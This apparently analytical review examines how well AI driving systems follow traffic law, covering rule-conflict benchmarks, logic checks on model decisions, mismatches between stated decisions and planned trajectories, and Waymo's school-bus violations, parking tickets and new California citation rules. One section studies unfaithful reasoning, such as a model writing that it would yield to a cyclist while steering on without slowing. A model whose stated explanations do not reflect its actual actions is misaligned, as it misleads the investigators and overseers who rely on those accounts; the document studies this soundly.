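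The correct answer to a level 5 question follows a fixed order of priority. Pedestrian safety comes first, followed by making way for emergency vehicles, directions from officers, traffic lights, signs, road markings, rights of way, defensive driving and finally emergency exceptions.

The test covered fourteen models. GPT-5 pro did best, but its accuracy fell from 87% on single rules to 44% on conflicts. Guessing would score 25%, and two of the smaller models scored barely higher at level 5. Thirty human drivers who answered 100 questions from each level scored above 98%.

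The researchers also tried to improve five of the weaker models by prompting them to reason in steps, then adding passages retrieved from the rule books, and finally fine-tuning them (training them further) on DriveCombo questions. Qwen3-VL-8B finished with the highest score on conflicts.

| Level | GPT-5 pro, images | GPT-5 pro, text only | Qwen3-VL-8B | With reasoning and retrieval | With fine-tuning as well |
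|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 89.2% | 72.5% | 75.8% | 90.3% |
| 2 | 83.7% | 87.0% | 66.6% | 69.1% | 89.8% |
| 3 | 72.1% | 77.5% | 63.8% | 68.4% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 69.8% | 75.8% | 55.4% | 59.7% | 78.7% |
| 5 | 44.2% | 47.4% | 35.0% | 40.9% | 60.2% |

Replacing the images with a written description raised GPT-5 pro's score by only two to six points, so poor vision explains little of the decline. The questions also got harder as scenes included more rules. With five rules, GPT-5 pro scored 61% at level 2 and 35% at level 5.

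The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved a lot since, so the 44% is a poor guide to what current models can do. The decline from level to level is more informative because it appears in all fourteen models.

### What the conflict questions measure

Some of the difficulty at level 5 comes from how the researchers made the questions. They told a language model to write borderline scenes that did not fully satisfy any single rule, with a correct answer that was "counterintuitive but reasonable" and not always the safest. The tested models also had to answer without seeing the priority order. That order is the same for all five countries, although the sources cited for it are two Chinese laws. A model that reasoned well about British law could still choose an answer that was marked wrong.

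GPT-5 pro was also one of three models that had to approve each question before it was added to the benchmark. It approved the level 5 answers when they came with an explanation, but chose a different option more than half the time when it had to answer alone. It may have approved the answers because of the explanations, or more than one option may have been defensible.

The instructions also contain a plain mistake. In the worked example for single-rule questions, an ambulance approaches from behind. According to the explanation, the right response is to pull over, but the answer key marks carrying on at the same speed as correct. The three-model check should have caught many errors of this kind, and people reviewed 5% of the approved questions.

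The human score is the best evidence that the questions have clear answers. How strong that evidence is depends on whether the 30 drivers knew the priority order, which the paper doesn't report. The evidence from fine-tuning is mixed. Fine-tuning let the model learn the hidden order from examples, but it improved the model's score about as much at level 4, where no order is needed, as at level 5.

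DriveCombo probably also omits the most common kind of legal exception, in which one rule forbids an action and another permits it. For example, the law generally forbids crossing a solid line but permits it to pass a stationary van. DriveCombo's definition of a conflict doesn't include such pairs. Before writing a question, a language model had to check that the rules could apply in the same scene. The prompt for this check includes an example in which one rule permits merging and two others forbid it, and marks the combination as impossible. A scene with the stationary van would probably fail the same check.

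### Why do the two tests give such different impressions?

DriveReg's 99% and DriveCombo's 44% point to opposite conclusions about whether language models can be trusted to apply traffic law. The choice of model doesn't explain the gap, because the higher score came from a system built on the older and weaker model.

The scoring explains part of the gap. In DriveReg, each correct yes-or-no verdict on an action earns credit, whereas in DriveCombo only choosing the right one of four options does. If each hard scene had three candidate actions and GPT-4o's errors were independent, its 86% on those scenes would mean that it judged all three actions correctly in about 64% of them (0.86³), which is not far from GPT-5 pro's 70% at level 4. On single, simple rules, the scores are close even without this adjustment, at 91% for GPT-4o alone and 87% for GPT-5 pro.

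DriveReg also receives the relevant law, which most of the models in DriveCombo had to recall from memory. Retrieving the law added only a few points for the small models in DriveCombo, but they may have used the retrieved text poorly, and DriveCombo did not test retrieval with GPT-5 pro. A rule book also often lacks a rule for choosing between two of its own provisions.

Much of the remaining gap comes from conflicts between rules. DriveReg's hard scenes combine several rules, but an action counts as compliant only if it breaks none of them, so the model never has to rank them. The two results are therefore compatible. A language model can apply a provision fairly reliably if it has the right text and a clear description of the scene, but there is little evidence that it can work out an unstated order of priority. Engineers could instead supply the order, as a rulebook does, and use the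 language model to determine which rules apply. Neither benchmark tests that combination.

### From words to movement

A correct verdict is useful only if the car acts on it. One option is to place a logical check between the language model's decision and the controls. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeAuto*, do this with a Markov logic network, a set of logical formulas with a weight for each. The probability of an action a is

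P(a) = exp(total weight of the formulas that a satisfies) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Some formulas express traffic rules from the California Driver Handbook, such as "a stop sign implies stopping or slowing down". Others favour whatever action the language model proposed.

Suppose the language model proposes accelerating at a red light and the only alternative is to stop. Let the formula "do what the model proposed" have a weight of 1 and "do not accelerate at a red light" a weight of 3. Accelerating satisfies only the first formula and scores e¹ ≈ 2.7. Stopping satisfies only the second and scores e³ ≈ 20.1, so its probability is 20.1/22.8, or about 88%. SafeAuto then overrides the proposal and prompts the language model again with the corrected action.

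The weights let the network allow for exceptions and uncertain facts, but they also mean that any rule can be outweighed. If the weight on the model's proposal were 4, the car would accelerate. Training sets the weights, partly from recordings of human driving, so a rule that drivers often break may end up with a low weight. Some formulas also require less than the law does. For example, a car that slows down at a stop sign without stopping satisfies the formula above.

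SafeAuto chose the right speed and steering behaviour in 74.6% of test questions on one dataset, compared with 61.6% for the best earlier method. Most of that gain seems to come from a separate component that retrieves similar scenes from past driving. That component alone raised accuracy on a related measure by 14%. The researchers report that the logical check still corrected some unsafe actions, although the language model's choices were already cautious.

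A model may state a lawful decision and then plan a path that doesn't match it. In *Commit2Drive*, Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026) examined MindDrive, a vision-language-action model that states a decision and then plans a trajectory. They sorted each trajectory into one of four classes: stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate. On 83.5% of frames, MindDrive's stated decision and its planned trajectory fell into different classes. Many of these mismatches were minor, and the two disagreed about whether to give way, by stopping or slowing, on 19.8% of frames. In recorded scenes where the two disagreed, the stated decision was wrong 71% of the time and the trajectory 13% of the time.

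Commit2Drive, the researchers' own model, is designed to make the trajectory follow the decision. It has to choose from a set of decisions that are safe and lawful in the current scene, and it adds a target, such as a speed or a stopping distance. A second part of the model turns the decision and target into a trajectory. Ordinary recordings can't teach the model to follow the decision, because each scene comes with only one, and the model can ignore it and copy the human's trajectory. The researchers therefore generated a trajectory for every other permitted decision, keeping the same path and changing the speed. Each scene then had several correct trajectories, distinguished only by the stated decision.

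This reduced the mismatch between decision and plan to 1.8% on ten test routes. A version of the model without the alternative trajectories had a mismatch of 25%. When the researchers forced the model to output a different decision, its plan matched the new decision at least 99% of the time, compared with less than a third of the time for MindDrive.

The car's actual movement still differed from the stated decision on 52.4% of frames, compared with 69.6% for MindDrive. The model makes a new plan at every step, so the car rarely carries out a whole plan. A car's movement can also match the decision more often than the plan does. With SimLingo, another model, the plan differed from the decision about half the time, but the movement differed from it only 21% of the time.

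During training, Commit2Drive counted a decision as unlawful only if it would cause a collision, or if it meant keeping speed or accelerating when the stop line of a red light or stop sign was within reach. All four decisions are about speed, so they can't represent a rule against crossing a solid line. The restriction also didn't clearly improve obedience to signs. On the routes that test traffic signs, Commit2Drive succeeded 59% of the time and MindDrive 61%, although Commit2Drive had the higher overall driving score. The researchers also state that training encourages the trajectory to match the decision but doesn't guarantee it.

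The design does allow rules to be added later. The trajectory depends on the decision and not on how the model reached it, so a hand-written rule can make the decision in place of the model. The researchers added one rule for red lights and another for imminent collisions without retraining. Decisions from these rules took about 5 milliseconds instead of 36, but the driving score on ten routes fell from 53.1 to 51.6.

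### Does the stated reasoning match the driving?

A car that cites the law before it acts would be easier to investigate after a violation, provided the stated reasoning influenced its action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning "faithful" if it reflects how the model chose its action. Reasoning can improve a model's driving without being faithful, and it can sound sensible without affecting the driving.

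The study began with Alpamayo, a family of driving models that write out their reasoning. On 200 scenes, an annotator compared the reasoning of a version trained by imitation with that of a version trained further by reinforcement learning. The reward used in the further training improved the driving but did not reliably improve the reasoning. The second version often planned a better path even when its reasoning was no better or was worse.

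The researchers then trained a separate model, Pinocchio, to look for breaks in the chain from image to action. It makes five checks:

- The description matches the scene.
- The justification follows from the description.
- The chosen manoeuvre follows from the justification.
- The trajectory carries out the manoeuvre.
- The trajectory also fits the justification.

In about 20,000 German scenes, 27.7% of the outputs from a planner trained by imitation passed all five. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only an accurate path raised this to 43.4%, and adding Pinocchio's scores to the reward raised it to 61.4%. The planned path was then about 4% further from the human driver's.

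These percentages depend on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that both labelled Pinocchio's training data and graded the results. Its judgements matched those of most human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. Any systematic mistakes in its judgements would still affect both the reward and the test. Dagda and colleagues' work on three Highway Code rules has the same problem, because it used one checker for both training and testing.

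A harder test used 66 scenes into which the researchers had edited a sudden hazard, such as a falling cyclist or a car on the wrong side of the road. They counted how often a model mentioned the hazard, responded to it and linked the two correctly. The planner trained with Pinocchio did so in 7.6% of scenes (about five) and Alpamayo in 4.6% (about three), so the 1.6-fold improvement reported in the paper is a difference of about two scenes. In one scene, Alpamayo generated reasoning that it would yield to a cyclist, but its trajectory steered without slowing down. The tests were open-loop, and none of the models had trained on artificially edited images, which may have lowered all the scores.

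Passing all five checks doesn't prove that the reasoning is faithful, because a model could choose its path first and then write a consistent justification. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change the reasoning and see whether the path changes. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) does this, and also removes from the image an object that the model's reasoning relies on. Zhang and colleagues cite it among several audits that found driving models' reasoning often ungrounded or only weakly connected to the trajectory. Their own test with forced decisions shows that Commit2Drive's final decision controls its plan, but it doesn't test the reasoning that led to the decision. If a car using such a model ran a red light, its written explanation alone would be weak evidence of the cause, but investigators could check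 it against the sensor data and the planned path.

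## How well do robotaxis obey conditional rules on public roads?

Since 2025, US investigators have been examining why Waymo's robotaxis drove past stopped school buses. This is an unusually well-documented case of a driverless fleet breaking a conditional rule. The duty to stop depends on a few visible signals, such as flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and cameras on some buses record vehicles that fail to stop.

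### From one bus in Atlanta to a federal inquiry

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and along its left side, passing close to students getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, learned of this from a news report and opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA judged that similar incidents had probably happened before, partly because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

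More evidence came from Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Waymo told the district on 5 November that it had updated its software to solve the problem. On 20 November the district's lawyer replied that Waymo cars had illegally passed five more buses since then, and demanded that the company stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo declined. The update did not reach every car until 17 November, so the cars in some of those five cases may still have been running the old software.

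In an email of 24 November, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office cited 19 documented incidents in Austin and asked whether Waymo planned a recall. Waymo decided on 2 December to issue one and filed it on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles but took none off the road, because Waymo owned them all and had already installed the update. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company considered the update sufficient and would not suspend service around schools.

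In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test, but the district's transport director said two or three more violations followed. By mid-January 2026, the district had counted 24 violations in total.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to find out whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The total number of incidents is confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

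The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. There were about 40 school days between the first known incident and 17 November 2025, and about 170 between then and the new inquiry. If, for example, 60 out of 100 incidents came after the update and were spread evenly, the rate fell from one per school day to about one every three school days. But if those 60 all happened before the end of March, within about 70 school days, the rate hardly changed at first. Telling these cases apart requires the incident dates, but NHTSA has published only the proportion.

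If Waymo has received no citations at all since March, that would be good evidence of improvement, because the period includes about three months of the new school year. It would be weaker evidence for cities without bus cameras, where an illegal pass is less likely to lead to a citation.

### The planner set off too early

Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars are designed not to obstruct priority vehicles, including buses. When a car was waiting for a school bus, its software sometimes calculated that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car moved off to clear the path.

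This feature had existed for some time without causing the problem. Then, in a software release dated 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how the car predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software wrongly determined that the car was obstructing a priority vehicle, and the feature made it drive on.

In rulebook terms, the planner ranked "do not obstruct a priority vehicle" above "stay stopped for a school bus". Waymo's update corrected that order. The fault appeared when engineers changed the prediction software, not the school bus rule. A test of the school bus rule alone could have missed it, because the two rules conflicted only when the software classified the car as obstructing someone.

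Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, doubts that this explains all the incidents. He writes in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that many of the videos show cars that did not visibly stop or even slow down. He also points out that a school bus does not move until its door is closed and its signals are off, so a waiting car has no reason to move out of its way.

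The counts partly support his doubts. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November, while Austin alone had documented 19 violations by late November. Some of the remaining violations may have had a different cause, though others may just not have led to citations. The recall update also included unspecified "other enhancements" to behaviour around school buses, which suggests Waymo had found more than one thing to improve.

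KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* quotes Riggs, an expert who examined the Austin cases and found that the Waymo cars were not entirely at fault in all of them. He argues that people are reporting different situations as if they were the same. If so, one correction to the planner probably wouldn't prevent them all.

### What the car could see

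According to GearCrushers' *Waymo recalls 3000 robotaxis after failing to stop for school buses*, a Waymo spokesperson said that in the Atlanta incident the bus was partly blocking the driveway the car was leaving, and that the car's sensors could not detect the bus's lights or stop sign.

That could explain why the car set off, but it explains less well why the car continued past the left side of the bus, where the stop arm was extended. A crossing arm was also extended at the front of the bus, and students were getting off nearby. A planner that treats "no visible red light" as "no red light" will make this mistake whenever the angle of the bus hides its lights. Koopman suggests treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading, whatever its lights show. The car would sometimes wait unnecessarily, but it would no longer need a clear view of the signals.

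### A wrong answer from Michigan

In Austin on 12 January 2026, a person gave an automated car the wrong information. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the incident from video evidence. The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends ways to prevent them.

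At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on an undivided road with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An oncoming Waymo car with no passengers was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Four other vehicles had already passed the bus, and another followed the Waymo car.

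The planner obeyed the rule until an agent gave it false information. In its preliminary account, the NTSB doesn't explain why the agent answered "No" or what the agent could see. The system's design also matters, because one wrong answer was enough to release a car that had correctly stopped. Waymo could have required a second opinion, or kept the car stationary while its own sensors still detected a flashing light or a stop arm. Waiting needlessly behind a bus would delay the car by a minute or two, but wrongly proceeding could kill a child.

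A better-trained planner would not have prevented this violation, and the ones in the recall report would have happened even with better-trained remote staff. The causes of the other incidents after the update are not public, and NHTSA's new inquiry is partly meant to find them. NHTSA had already asked Waymo, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), to explain what the software decided in each incident, what remote assistance did, and when either may let a car pass a stopped bus.

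### How much of the planner is learned?

Koopman speculates that the school bus problem came from a switch to end-to-end machine learning, which he expects to handle ordinary driving well but to be hard to correct in rare cases. The recall report doesn't confirm this. It mentions a new prediction method, but not whether that method is learned, or whether the feature for priority vehicles is hand-coded or learned.

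Waymo's general descriptions don't settle the question either. Its separate validation layer ought to reject a trajectory that passes a school bus's extended stop arm. The recall report doesn't mention this layer. It may have lacked the rule, received incorrect information, or not been part of the recalled software.

Other companies, such as Tesla, Wayve and Woven by Toyota, have publicly described their general approaches, but not which traffic rules a network learned and which ones a separate program enforces. So it isn't yet possible to compare learned and hand-written planners by their violations on the road.

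### When the police hold back the traffic

Police orders can be much harder to recognise than a stopped school bus, which displays a standard signal. In a traffic break, a patrol car moves slowly back and forth across the lanes of a motorway to hold back the vehicles behind it. There is no sign forbidding overtaking, so drivers have to understand what the officer is doing.

On 10 November 2026, a video showed a Waymo car encountering what appears to have been a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the car sped past other traffic, came dangerously close to a California Highway Patrol vehicle, and then seemed to try to pass the patrol cars, at one point switching on its turn signal.

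Signalling and changing lanes is the right response to an ordinary slow vehicle. If the planner classified the patrol car as one, it followed the usual rule but missed the order that overrode that rule. But the video doesn't show what the robotaxi had detected, whether it would have completed the manoeuvre, or whether remote staff were involved. The Highway Patrol had not commented when Maxwell wrote.

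This incident alone would be weak evidence, but Waymo and its regulator have reported related problems. In *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), NHTSA acknowledges a June recall of 3,871 Waymo vehicles. In July the agency warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers, according to Tsipursky's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026). Both problems involve temporary instructions that replace the usual rules for a stretch of road, and a planner can't get those instructions from a map made earlier.

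Tsipursky wants federal tests in which a manufacturer must demonstrate what its car does when an officer's directions conflict with a traffic signal, and when the car's confidence drops. The proposal would also define the powers of remote staff and require a log of what they authorise, which would have been useful after one of them gave a wrong answer from Michigan.

### Are 8,309 parking tickets a mistake?

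Waymo received 8,309 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, according to city data that the news site Gazetteer SF obtained. The tickets cost $957,008, or about $115 each. Waymo received 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in the first six and a half months of 2026, so the weekly number rose from about 80 to nearly 150 as the fleet grew.

The locations suggest that many of the tickets were for recurring errors. In the blog post *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, Herger (2026) reports 577 tickets at one address near Fisherman's Wharf, 369 at an address two blocks away, and 288 on a single street in the financial district. These three places account for about 15% of the total. The most common offence, with 2,038 tickets, was stopping in a space reserved for particular vehicles, such as tour buses.

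Herger argues that the cars stop there because passengers want to get in or out, and that San Francisco has too few legal places close enough to do so. That makes the violations look more like the company's choice about service than a planning error. A planner may have the wrong information about a kerb the first time a car stops there, but after dozens of tickets at one address, the company could remove that stop from its map. The fines total about $12,000 a week for a Bay Area fleet of more than 1,200 cars. That is roughly $10 per car each week, a small price for convenient stops.

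The records don't prove that anyone at Waymo made this calculation. A spokesperson said the company pays the tickets through a city programme for fleets and is working to improve its parking. The tickets might also result from outdated curb data, or from the software choosing a legal space and failing to reach it. Herger's defence is stronger for a brief stop than for a wait of several minutes in a bus space, and the ticket totals don't separate the two.

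The numbers are much smaller in Austin. Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit*, citing city records obtained by The Wall Street Journal, lists 83 tickets since 2024, with fines of $9,325. Of these, 64 were for stopping in tow-away zones, 13 for unpaid meters and nine for double parking. These add up to 86, so some tickets may list more than one offence. Stopping in tow-away zones accounts for about three-quarters of the tickets, which again suggests a policy or a persistent gap in the map rather than random mistakes.

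Tesla's rolling stops, which led to its 2022 recall, were more clearly a choice, because the company built the feature on purpose. Engineers need to know whether a violation is an error or a choice because the fixes differ. More training data may correct an error, but if the planner ranks a convenient stop above a parking rule, the company has to change that ranking.

Some parking violations are also far more serious than others, which a total count doesn't show. In January 2025, police in Austin had a Waymo car towed after it stopped partly across an active railway crossing.

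### How do police cite a car without a driver?

A parking ticket is simple to issue because it goes to the vehicle's owner. School bus cameras in Austin also identify the vehicle rather than the person driving, and the school district sent Waymo tickets of $300 each. A police officer who stops a car for running a red light normally cites the driver, which isn't possible when the car has no driver.

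Since 1 July 2026, California has let officers issue a "Notice of AV Noncompliance" to the manufacturer instead. Maxwell explains that the notice covers violations of the state's vehicle code and local traffic laws, such as running a red light, failing to yield to a pedestrian or driving into an emergency scene. The company must report the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer believes the car's behaviour was dangerous and requests a priority review.

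The department can respond by restricting how many cars operate, where they drive, how fast, or in what conditions. These powers may matter more than the notice itself. A human driver who keeps passing school buses can lose their licence, and a limit on where the fleet may drive has a comparable effect on a company with thousands of cars, whereas a single $300 ticket does not.

The same regulations cover orders that arrive during a drive. Emergency workers must be able to reach a remote operator within 30 seconds, and local officials can order a company to clear its vehicles from an area within two minutes. Officials can therefore instruct the fleet without relying on each car to interpret a hand signal or a patrol car's movements. These provisions would not help much with an order that takes effect in a few seconds, such as a traffic break that begins just ahead.

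California's rule may also produce better data, because it requires companies to report notices that previously had no standard form. The number of notices will still depend on how many officers are watching and how many miles the cars drive.

### Do human drivers obey the school bus rule better?

Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. By mid-January 2026, Austin's bus cameras had recorded a little over 7,000 illegal passes by human drivers and Waymo's cars together. Waymo's cars made 24 of these, or about one in 300, but they were also a small share of the city's cars.

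Koopman adjusts for fleet size by counting violations per car. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin, so its 24 violations come to about 12 per 100 cars. He estimates about 1 per 100 for human-driven cars in the area.

His comparison doesn't account for distance. NHTSA's figures of roughly 2,000 vehicles and two million miles a week give about 1,000 miles per vehicle each week, while a private car that covers 12,000 miles a year averages about 230. Adjusting for this shrinks the gap from twelve times to a little under three. The gap could be wider, because the 7,000 passes may cover a full year and Waymo's 24 cover about five months, or narrower if Waymo's cars spend more of their time on streets with school buses.

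The Austin figures suggest that Waymo was worse than human drivers at obeying the school bus rule in late 2025, but they are too rough to show by how much. The best measure would be violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many such encounters each of its vehicles had had.

Austin police also report that about 98% of drivers who received a school bus citation in the first semester did not receive a second. Koopman takes this as evidence that people learn from a ticket better than the fleet does. Exposure explains part of the difference, since one driver encounters far fewer buses than 200 robotaxis do. Still, all the cars run the same software, so a fleet should be able to learn from one mistake faster than thousands of separate drivers can. Waymo had promised that an update would correct the behaviour everywhere.

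A few dozen illegal passes without a collision are too few to show that Waymo is safer around school buses than human drivers. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, says he is confident that it is safer and points out that none of the incidents involved a collision. But even if one pass in a hundred hit somebody, there would be about a 79% chance of no collision in 24 passes.

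Waymo's crash record is much stronger evidence of its overall safety than a few dozen illegal school bus passes, because it covers a great deal of ordinary driving. Waymo reports twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have, and an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes. These results can't show whether the cars obey the school bus rule, because crash statistics leave out illegal passes that hit nobody.

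Koopman therefore wants robotaxis to be at least as safe as a careful, competent human driver in every situation, not just on average. By that standard, Waymo should have kept its cars away from school buses until it had solved the problem. Suspending the service could have made the roads more dangerous overall, though, if passengers had switched to human-driven cars. But the district's request covered only about eight hours on school days, so Waymo could have met most of Koopman's demand without giving up the whole service.

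Evidence on other operators is too uneven to rank them by compliance. In San Francisco, Cruise had a higher crash rate than Waymo, but crash rates leave out violations that don't cause a crash. Baidu runs a robotaxi service in China, and Sun and colleagues tested its Apollo software in a simulator. They used an older version in scenarios designed to provoke violations, so their results don't give a violation rate for Baidu's cars on Chinese roads.
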